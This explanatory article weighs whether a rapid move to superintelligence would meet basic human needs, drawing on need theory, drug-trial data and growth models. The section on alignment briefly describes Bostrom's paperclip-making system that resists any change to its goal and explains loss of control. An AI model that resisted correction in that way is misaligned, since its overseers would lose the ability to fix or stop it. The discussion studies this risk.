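# Would a rapid transition from narrow AI to superintelligence serve broad human needs?

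## What is being claimed, and what counts as a human need?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. It remains hypothetical, and specialists disagree about whether or when anyone will build it and how fast it ought to come. Advocates of a fast transition appeal to human need, arguing that delay harms people who fall ill, go hungry or die for lack of things that a greater intelligence might provide. Critics fear that a fast transition would leave people unable to correct the systems they had built, or that most of the gains would go to a few companies and states.

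### Early statements of the claim

The best-known early version of the claim comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In the next sentence, Good suggests that engineers might have to understand the human brain better before they could design one.

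Later writers took up a different passage of the paper, in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process behind it is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

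Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints that condition, but the quotation site organism.earth puts a full stop just before it, which turns a conditional forecast into an unconditional one. The condition makes the passage much less comforting, because people's control over the machine would depend on the machine's own cooperation.

The reasoning also doesn't establish how fast the transition would be. It gives grounds for thinking that machines could take over machine design from people, but under the definition each round of design could take an afternoon or a decade. Good was plainly too optimistic about dates. He forecast, in a sentence collected by organism.earth, that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

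Nearly forty years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked whether people should speed up the development of superintelligence or delay it. He found it hard to think of a problem that such a system could not solve or help to solve. He thought that, with advanced nanotechnology (engineering matter at the molecular scale), it could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction, and give people an indefinite lifespan.

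Bostrom's case for haste, though, rests less on these benefits than on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face that risk at some point. Other dangers are coming too, such as nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. If superintelligence came first, it could help people avoid the nanotechnology danger, whereas in the reverse order they would have to survive nanotechnology and then face superintelligence as well. Bostrom therefore concluded that the overall risk seems smallest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

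Speed and care conflict whenever care takes time. In the argument from order, the danger of superintelligence is a fixed risk that people face once, early or late. If more years of safety research would reduce that risk, then waiting has a benefit that the argument leaves out. The argument also depends on superintelligence coming anyway. Someone who thinks governments could hold it off for a long time need not accept that the only choice is when to take the risk.

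Bostrom's own answer has varied with whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reasoned from what philosophers call an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people. He argued that each year of technological delay loses an enormous number of lives that could be lived across the reachable universe, but that a standard utilitarian should still maximise safety rather than pace, because a disaster could prevent all of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) took a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist now. Most of these people will die within decades unless medicine changes radically, so on this view even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Even so, under many of his assumptions the best course is to move quickly to highly capable systems and then pause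 briefly before deploying them fully.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Bostrom uses the terms for different kinds of AI loosely in his 2026 paper because his reasoning does not depend on the exact boundaries between them. But the boundaries matter when asking whether people need superintelligence at all, since a less capable kind of AI might do the same good with less danger.

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or field. A current example is software that predicts the structures of proteins. The example in Bostrom's 2003 essay was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence goes far beyond the best of them, and Bostrom wanted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills included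 in the comparison. He ruled out corporations and the scientific community. They manage feats that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as a single intellect, and in many fields they do worse than one person would. (Nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community".)

This exclusion leaves some cases unclear. Software is easy to copy, so whoever had one AGI could soon run a great many, and a large workforce of copies might complete decades' worth of medical research without any one of them surpassing the best human scientist. Whether that workforce would count as a superintelligence depends on how tightly the copies were integrated. The answer matters to the argument because some of the benefits that people credit to superintelligence could come from systems short of it, though an advocate who hopes for cures may not mind which kind of system produces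 them.

The phrase "from narrow AI to superintelligence" fits the period in which this debate took shape. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) has one section on the near future of AI and another on keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence, as if the two were far apart. In late 2026 the phrase is only half right, because the leading systems are already general. The same language model writes software, works on advanced mathematics, translates, and answers questions about law and medicine. These systems are also uneven, and a model may outdo specialists on a problem whose answer a computer can check but go wrong on a long project that requires judgement about what is worth doing. Narrow systems still exist and do valuable work, but a transition that began now would start from systems more general than Deep Blue and less consistent than AGI would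 be.

"Rapid" also needs a definition, because it can refer to how soon superintelligence arrives or to how long the final stretch before it lasts. A short final stretch could begin next year or in 2070, and a long one that began early might still end before a short one that began later. In 2003, Bostrom wanted superintelligence soon, and he separately thought that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". Here a rapid transition is one that takes about two years or less to go from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. The two-year figure is a convention, chosen because it is short compared with the time people usually need to negotiate a treaty or take a new drug through trials. The definition doesn't assume that a transition would happen that fast, which is a matter of evidence.

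Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend for it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. An argument in Bostrom's 2003 essay links the two. If a system whose top goal is X changed that goal to Y, X would become less likely to come about, so the change would be a mistake by the system's current standard. Bostrom offered this as reassurance that a system that starts out friendly has no reason to stop being friendly. But the argument applies to any goal, and his own example of a goal gone wrong is a system that exists only to make paperclips and resists with all its might any attempt to give it another purpose. An alignment error in a sufficiently powerful system could therefore lead to loss of control. The argument assumes that the system has one explicit top goal, which Bostrom proposed as a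 way to build superintelligence. It does not describe how today's models work.

Alignment also does not settle whose intentions count. An aligned system might serve only the small group that commissioned it, a danger Bostrom listed alongside honest mistakes in design.

### Needs, wants and market demand

According to orthodox welfare economics, individuals are the best judges of their own interests, and what they choose to buy shows what they prefer. On that view, a superintelligence serves people to the extent that it satisfies their preferences, and market value is a fair measure of how well it does so.

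The social policy scholar Ian Gough rejects this standard in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (2014). He borrows an example from the philosopher Henry Shue, in which an epicure wants a little more seasoning and a starving child wants a little water. To the economist, both have a preference, and they differ only in how much each is willing to pay. Gough adds that preferences adapt, as deprived people lower their hopes to fit what they can get. Markets and institutions also shape what people want, so it is circular to judge them by how well they satisfy those wants.

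The circularity would be worse with superintelligence. Bostrom expected it to develop, among other technologies, fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation. A system with that power could satisfy everyone's preferences by changing them. Measures of happiness have the same weakness. People therefore need to judge the transition by a standard that the system could not meet by altering their moods or desires.

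A theory of needs offers such a standard. A basic need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever else that person wants. Doyal and Gough (1991) give the fullest account in *A theory of human need*, arguing that all people have objective needs for health and autonomy. They define serious harm as being fundamentally disabled in pursuing one's own idea of a good life. In their account, a person must be able to form aims, hold beliefs about how to reach them, and act in order to pursue any goal at all. An accident victim in a deep coma is alive but can do none of this, so the physical need is for health, not just survival. Cultures explain tuberculosis in different ways, but in all of them people with the disease become disabled and try to recover.

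The other basic need, autonomy, is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. In Gough's restatement, it varies with a person's mental health, understanding of their own culture, and opportunities. He places critical autonomy above this level. It is the capacity to compare the rules of one's own society with those of other societies, to work with other people to change the rules of one's own, and to leave if necessary. Critical autonomy requires some political freedom.

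The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef drew up a longer list. Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn (1989) wrote *Human Scale Development* in response to what they saw as a crisis in Latin America, and sought a theory of needs on which to base development. EnvJustice (2012) lists the nine needs in Max-Neef's model as subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, leisure, creation, identity and freedom. He held that these needs are the same in all cultures and periods, and that only the means of meeting them, which he called satisfiers, change. Food and shelter, for example, are satisfiers of subsistence, and both take many forms. Max-Neef (2007), in *Fundamental Human Needs*, insisted that no need except subsistence ranks above another. Including participation among the needs limits any plan to let machines provide for people, because a machine can grow someone's food but cannot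 participate for her.

The case of a diabetic shows how need, want and demand differ. She needs insulin, Gough points out, even if she has never heard of it, because the need is a fact about her body. Once a doctor explains her illness, she will want it too. If she cannot pay, there is still no market demand, because demand in the economist's sense is a want backed by money. A firm that follows demand alone has no reason to supply her. Her need would be met if AI made insulin cheap enough for her to afford, or if a government bought it for her, but not if insulin improved and its price stayed the same.

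In *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay on Doyal and Gough's book, Kate Soper poses a dilemma for any theory of universal needs. If the needs are kept abstract, few relativists will object, but the theory will give policymakers little help. If the theory specifies what would satisfy those needs, relativists will call the result one culture's ideal in disguise. Gough's reply is to look for features that satisfiers share everywhere, such as the calories in food, and to have experts settle the details with the people affected. This works better for some needs than for others. We can know that a child with malaria needs treatment without resolving any dispute about culture. People disagree far more about how much political freedom autonomy requires, and the argument about superintelligence is hardest to settle on that question.

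Needs also do not substitute for one another, so more schooling does not help someone who is starving. And they have thresholds, beyond which more food or safety brings no further gain in health or autonomy. Gough sets the standard at the best level of health and autonomy that any society now attains, or at a higher level if that is materially feasible, so the threshold rises with technology. Someone who dies of old age at 95 has no unmet need today, because nobody anywhere could have prevented her death. If a superintelligence could halt ageing, her death for lack of treatment would arguably become an unmet need like the diabetic's. Advocates of a rapid transition can therefore cite ageing in support of their case, but only once a treatment is shown to be feasible.

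### Three tests

From this account come three tests for any transition to superintelligence.

The first is whether people's basic needs are met. Scientific discoveries and economic growth count only so far as they bring people up to the threshold for health and autonomy.

The second is whether those needs are met for nearly everyone, since every human being has them. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the obstetric forceps, which a family of London barber-surgeons developed in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and infants in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. They entered standard practice only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar device of his own in 1723, so the need went largely unmet for about a century after the technology existed.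 By contrast, Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern seat belt in 1959, let other manufacturers use the patent without royalties, and the belt spread quickly around the world.

A test of sufficiency would allow the owners of AI to become immensely richer than other people, provided that nearly everyone was above the threshold. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2003 that if the benefits were vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also find that the argument from human rights and essential goods loses its force once people's underlying needs are met, although they give other arguments for a wider claim.

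The third test is whether people keep a say over their own lives. Strictly, this is part of the need for autonomy, but it deserves its own test because a general improvement could hide its loss. A population might be healthy and well fed but unable to change any of the rules it lives under. Bostrom warned of a "false utopia" in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's central claim is that everyone has a right to benefit materially from advanced technology, which they distinguish from a right to a say in how it is governed.

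Because needs do not substitute for one another, no gain in health can make up for a loss of self-government, and the self-government of the healthy cannot compensate people who die waiting for a cure. Those people lose their autonomy as well as their health. Need theory helps identify what is at stake on each side, but it provides no way to choose when a society cannot secure both.

### The argument in four premises

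The case for a rapid transition can now take a form that allows each step to be checked:

1. A superintelligence could meet basic needs that would otherwise stay unmet.
2. If it arrived fast, it would meet them for more people.
3. People would keep control at that speed.
4. The benefits would reach most people.

If all four hold, a rapid transition would serve broad human needs.

The premise about unmet needs depends heavily on the word "otherwise", because the fair comparison is with what people could achieve by other means, including narrower AI. Some needs go unmet because nobody knows how to meet them. One example, from Bostrom, is regrowing the lost neurons of an Alzheimer's patient, which seems to require greater intelligence. Other needs go unmet even though people have long known how to meet them. Insulin and clean water exist, but the people without them lack money or a government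 that can deliver them. A superintelligence might help there too, by lowering costs or improving administration. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh judge that present AI systems may not yet be necessary for securing human rights in many of their standard uses, though they expect that this could change.

The premise about speed is that, from a fixed starting point, a shorter transition ends earlier, so people who would have died in the interval live to benefit. Bostrom puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. How many of those deaths a superintelligence would prevent, and how soon after its arrival, is conjecture.

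The other premises depend most heavily on the one about control. If people could no longer correct their AI systems, they could not ensure that the cures arrived or were shared. However, an outcome can fail the test about keeping a say without meeting the definition of loss of control. An AI government that looked after everyone well but that nobody could remove would not obviously be acting against people's interests, yet people would still have lost their say.

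The premise about distribution is weaker than the test it is supposed to satisfy, because it covers "most people" rather than "nearly everyone". A transition could meet the premise by benefiting nine people in ten while missing the poorest tenth, who have the greatest needs. One person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, according to the World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, and two billion people lack internet access.

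The argument needs all four of its premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a 41 per cent chance. The premises are not independent, however, because a group that controlled a superintelligence alone could decide both who benefits and who has a say. Not every advocate would accept that the argument must be more likely true than not. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Such a patient may reasonably accept poor odds if the alternative is certain death and success would bring many good years. This comparison defends the transition as a gamble worth taking, which is different from claiming that it would serve human needs. The defence depends on how one values the lives at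 stake as much as on any forecast about AI.

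## Could a superintelligence end most disease?

The premise that a superintelligence could meet needs that would otherwise go unmet is most plausible in medicine, because many diseases still have no known cure. Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure them all, but he refers readers to other works for how it might do so.

Dario Amodei makes the case in detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he tries to estimate how much faster medicine would advance with AI systems working as researchers. Amodei used to work as a biologist and now runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, so he has an obvious interest in the answer. He concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits.

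The "powerful AI" Amodei had in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and it could direct laboratory robots or human technicians. Such a system is somewhere near the border between AGI and superintelligence, so Amodei assumes a less capable system than Bostrom does.

### Returns to intelligence

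Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much faster a task goes when the people or machines doing it get smarter and nothing else changes. He introduces the idea with the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

Amodei names five things that can hold up research however clever the researchers are: the pace of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Biologists face the first three every day. Bacterial cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies in people often take years. Much of the data is noisy, and Amodei's own measurements of proteins didn't show which types of cell the proteins were in, or where in the cell they were.

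Amodei expects greater intelligence to speed up the invention of methods like CRISPR (a tool for editing chosen stretches of DNA), cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines, though it would not make bacteria grow faster. He estimates that biologists make about one discovery of this importance a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in the field.

He thinks talent limits the number of discoveries more than laboratory time does, for several reasons. A very small group of researchers makes them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Successful projects also often began as cheap afterthoughts. Since most of the discoveries probably don't depend on one another, a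 large population of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

On this basis, Amodei guessed that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, delivering the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments depend on the results of others and too many would have to work the first time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar figure for technology in general, a century of progress in a decade, once AI can substitute for human researchers.

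The step from discoveries to treatments is the weakest part of this argument. Amodei holds that nearly everything else in medicine follows from the new methods, but the treatments can be slow to arrive. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023, more than a decade after scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool.

His forecasts for those 5 to 10 years included the prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He also thought that cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more. The trend he cites, a drop in cancer death rates of about 2 per cent a year over the last few decades, is too slow to produce such a fall in that time. At that rate, cancer death rates would be 64 per cent lower after 50 years and 87 per cent lower after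 100, and a fall of 95 per cent would take nearly 150 years.

In September, Amodei (2026) restated the claim more boldly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". His 2024 timeline began with the arrival of powerful AI, whereas this one begins now, so the two agree only if powerful AI is already here or about to arrive. In the same essay, he asks AI companies to slow down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, yet Amodei still thinks an extra year or two for safety work would be worth having.

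### One drug, from target to patient

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval in the United States than any other drug described as AI-discovered. Development began with a target, a molecule in the body that a drug might act on. The target was TYK2, an enzyme that relays signals in the immune system, and researchers then had to find a compound that would block it. The company Nimbus discovered zasocitinib using physics-based simulation and machine learning, and the Japanese drugmaker Takeda later acquired the drug for $4 billion.

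After tests in cells and animals, a drug goes through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures, which it credits to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Participants | What it tests | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Safety and dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Signs of benefit, side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
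| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Benefit against alternatives, safety at scale | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Zasocitinib got through all three. Two large trials compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, a pill already on the market (Fierce Biotech, 2026, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*). After 16 weeks, 61.3 per cent of the patients taking zasocitinib in one trial and 51.9 per cent in the other had improved by at least 90 per cent on a standard severity scale, compared with 5 and 4 per cent of those on the placebo and about 16 per cent of those on apremilast in both trials. In June, zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same target (Taylor, 2026, *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*). The FDA's decision is due in early 2027.

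Most drugs do much worse. Multiplying the three rates in the table gives about 6 or 7 applications for approval from every 100 drugs that enter human trials. If half the drugs that entered phase 3 passed it, the number would be nearly 12.

The three phases take about two to six and a half years if run back to back. Drug development as a whole typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025). Discovery, laboratory and animal tests, gaps between stages, and the regulator's review take up the rest.

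Suppose a successful drug takes 12.5 years. Trials take 4.25 of those years, the middle of the FDA's ranges. The rest of the split is an assumption: five years for discovery, one for review, and 2.25 for animal tests and gaps. If AI made discovery almost instant, the drug would arrive after 7.5 years, or 40 per cent sooner. If AI also removed the animal tests and the gaps, 5.25 years of trials and review would remain, which faster discovery cannot shorten.

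Higher success rates also save time because fewer drugs fail, although a drug that would have succeeded anyway gets through trials no faster. At present rates, about 16 drugs must enter trials for each one that reaches an application, and together they take about 31 years of trial time. If AI doubled the success rates in phases 2 and 3, four drugs would be enough, and the trial time would fall to about 10 years.

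Patients don't wait the full 31 years, because companies test many drugs in parallel. But parallel attempts help much less when they share a mistake. If a theory about the cause of Alzheimer's is wrong, twenty drugs based on it will probably all fail. Extra intelligence might therefore help most in choosing the target, before anyone designs a molecule. Zasocitinib provides no evidence about this, because other companies were already developing or selling drugs that target TYK2.

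### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Zasocitinib's results show that a drug developed with some help from machine learning can work well, but not how much the machine learning contributed. AIAIAI.FYI notes that there is no agreed bar for calling a drug "AI-discovered" and that people dispute the label even in this case. As of October 2026, no such drug had full FDA approval. One earlier candidate had ended in phase 1, and another had failed an early phase 2 trial. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, presented the closely watched AI drugs as a test still to come. One drug passing phase 3 cannot show whether AI raises success rates, because some drugs would pass even at ordinary rates. Researchers would have to compare many AI-assisted drugs with similar drugs developed without AI.

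Zasocitinib is also a daily treatment, and between a quarter and a third of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, says in *Arc Discoveries* that nobody has ever cured a complex disease, a category in which he includes most cancers, most autoimmune diseases and most diseases that destroy nerve cells. Collison hopes the Arc Institute can help to change this, and he expects AI to revolutionise biology. But Amodei's list consists largely of complex diseases, so most of his forecasts would require something medicine has never done.

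The gains are clearer at the earliest stages. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed working binders, proteins that attach to a chosen molecule, for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22 and 35 per cent of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic considers typical. Anthropic ran the test itself, and compared the results with that usual range rather than with people working on the same targets under the same conditions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic also acknowledged that a binder is only the first step towards a drug.

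Paperwork has sped up even more. Buntz reports Anthropic's statement that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to document a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Ten weeks is about 1.5 per cent of 12.5 years.

The most publicised result of 2026 is the kind of discovery on which Amodei's estimate depends. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents (copies of Claude that can plan and carry out tasks) spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for them and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or even months.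 One agent noticed a string of short DNA repeats beside one of the genes, an arrangement that looks like CRISPR.

Human scientists did the laboratory work, which Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes. They put the repeats into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria made small RNA molecules from them, as data from a 2022 experiment on an infected microbe had suggested. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses these RNA molecules, or that anyone could edit genes with the system, which Anthropic named ART. Amodei called the finding preliminary. If ART turns out to be another CRISPR, research on it is now roughly where CRISPR research was in the 1980s, when biologists had seen CRISPR's repeats but did not know what they were for.

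Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Mestre came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them. He had not published his findings, but he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript with Claude while using it for work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

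Mestre told CNN that he could not prove that Anthropic had used his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that human knowledge and direction played a larger part in the search than "autonomous discovery" implies. The agents did start from five example enzymes the scientists supplied. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without seeing what the agents did.

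It matters for Amodei's estimate whether AI finds things that people would otherwise have found much later, though patients have little reason to care who saw the repeats first. The search was fast, but a person had found these enzymes four years earlier, and another scientist told The New York Times, which first published the Irish Times article, that many people in the field knew of them.

### Could the trials go faster?

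Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. He expects better drugs to pass trials much faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If trials took about a year per drug and many ran at once, his forecast for the decade could still hold.

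He is right about the size of the effect. Zasocitinib outperformed the placebo by so much that a trial with a dozen or so patients in each group would probably have detected the difference. But phase 3 trials also look for rare harms. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers must treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. If the harm takes three years to appear, they must also follow those people for three years. The covid trials also benefited from the virus's fast spread, because enough people in the placebo groups soon fell ill. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it would have to run for many years.

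Researchers could save much of this time if they knew in advance how a drug would behave in people. They rely on tests in cells and animals, which often predict this poorly, and two-thirds of the drugs that reach phase 2 go no further. Amodei hopes AI will produce better animal and cell models, or even simulations of the body.

But a simulation has to learn from data, and the right data may not exist. AlphaFold, the narrow system that predicts protein structures, learned from a specialised collection that scientists had built over decades. For many questions in biology there is "no single unambiguous source of truth", as someone involved in training such models put it in SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs*. Even good data can mislead a machine. Anthropic's *agents in biology* gives examples, such as treating a partial genome as complete or mixing records from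 two databases. Better databases would fix errors like these. It is harder to find out what a new kind of drug does in the human body over five years, because at some point people have to take it for that long.

Amodei also thinks AI could help governments reform the clinical trial system, or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. That might save a lot of time, but governments could do it now. Disagreement about how much risk patients should take is stopping them, and more intelligence won't necessarily resolve it.

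Ageing is the hardest case for all of these replies. Amodei notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, but accepts that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. Slowing ageing is a different problem, and probably several, because DNA damage, failing immunity and stiffening arteries may each need their own treatment. Someone whose cancer is cured at 85 still has an 85-year-old heart. Some evidence does support Amodei, since existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent.

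A human trial that measured lifespan directly would take decades. Amodei therefore suggests that the most important need may be a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is slowing ageing. A drug must not be able to improve the biomarker without slowing ageing itself, as hair dye hides grey hair without extending life. Researchers could save years by testing a candidate biomarker on stored blood samples from people whose later health they know. But those people never took the new drug, so the samples cannot show whether the biomarker still predicts health in people who do.

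Bostrom is hopeful about superintelligence but doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly. He writes that many medical innovations must go through long clinical trials and then need more time to reach enough people to make a difference worldwide. He thinks AI short of AGI, or specialised systems, could produce effective anti-ageing therapies, but considers this more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

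The same reasoning applies to the first years after superintelligence arrives, although in Bostrom's simple timing model, death rates fall as soon as it is successfully launched. A superintelligence would still need factories, and it would still need trials unless it could predict a drug's effects so well that regulators and patients agreed to skip most of the testing. They would have to trust its predictions before they had years of results to check them against.

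## Could it end poverty and reduce dangers that all people share?

Poverty differs from most of the diseases on Amodei's list because people already know how to grow enough food, pipe clean water and build solid houses. A superintelligence might still help if faster invention, or machines that build more machines, made goods so plentiful that the poorest could have them too.

### Faster invention

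In a Forethought paper, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by only about 4 per cent a year. Once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires, they expect AI research effort to grow at least fivefold each year. That is their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement.

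More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and when many of them work at once they duplicate one another's work. The model allows for both effects:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. To make technology advance ten times as fast, effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 to the power of 0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, because the easy ideas run out ten times as quickly. Over a decade, effort must rise about 620-fold. In the conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold, which in the model yields more than three centuries of progress.

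That leaves a huge margin for error, but its size depends on the form of the equation. AI can think faster without making experiments run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, and that fields such as mathematics hardly need any. But in a footnote they try an equation in which extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for results. Technology then grows by 19.6 per cent a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A tenfold speed-up needs 15 per cent, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. The forecast therefore depends on how much of research consists of waiting for results, as in drug trials.

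A century of technological progress would help a poor person a lot if she received her share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit technology with raising average incomes by about 1 per cent a year over the last century, which compounds to a factor of 2.7. The same growth would raise an income of $2 a day to $5.40. But they do not claim that incomes would rise that much within the decade, because new technology takes time to spread, and much of the last century's technology still hasn't reached people who live on $2 a day.

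### Machines that build machines

Today a factory owner gains little from buying more machines than workers can run. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, factories could make the robots that build and staff the next factories, and output would compound.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculated how quickly an economy could copy itself if robots and computer chips replaced human workers. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it, compared with decades in today's economy.

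The calculation assumes no new inventions and no AI beyond AGI, so if Binder is right, this kind of plenty would not require superintelligence. Someone who wants it for the sake of the poor has a reason to want AGI and good robots, but would need another reason to want superintelligence.

People disagree about whether AGI would bring good robots. Binder thinks that a system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and he points out that people have done skilled work with remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the older observation that movement and perception, which people find easy, are hard for machines. Its growth model assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so output can grow without limit only if the economy does ever more of these tasks or if each additional unit of them becomes ever more valuable.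 If computing power is limited, people may keep doing such tasks because automating them costs too much. If it is unlimited, the only tasks they are certain to keep are those that no amount of computing could automate.

Binder answers the milder version of this worry well by pointing out that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Growth would stop eventually, but ending poverty doesn't require unlimited growth.

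### Energy, materials and time

Human energy use equals about 0.01 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that people could use a hundred times as much energy as they do now by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the oceans, an area slightly smaller than Australia. Ordinary solar panels convert only about a fifth of the light that hits them, so they would have to cover several times that area. With current designs, the panels would also need 20 billion tons of copper, about three times the amount in all known and estimated undiscovered deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect miners to turn to rock that contains less copper and engineers to find substitutes.

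Ending poverty would not come close to these limits. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and meeting basic needs would take far less.

Construction time is a more immediate problem. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and current supply is enough for about 500,000 robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year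 by the end of 2030.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a robot could work about five times the hours of a full-time employee. If so, ten million robots would add the labour of 50 million people to a world in which billions do physical work. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots and assume ordinary human managers are in charge, so a superintelligence might well do better. But Binder includes such robots and still expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time. A two-year transition to superintelligence could be over before the new factories made much difference to anyone.

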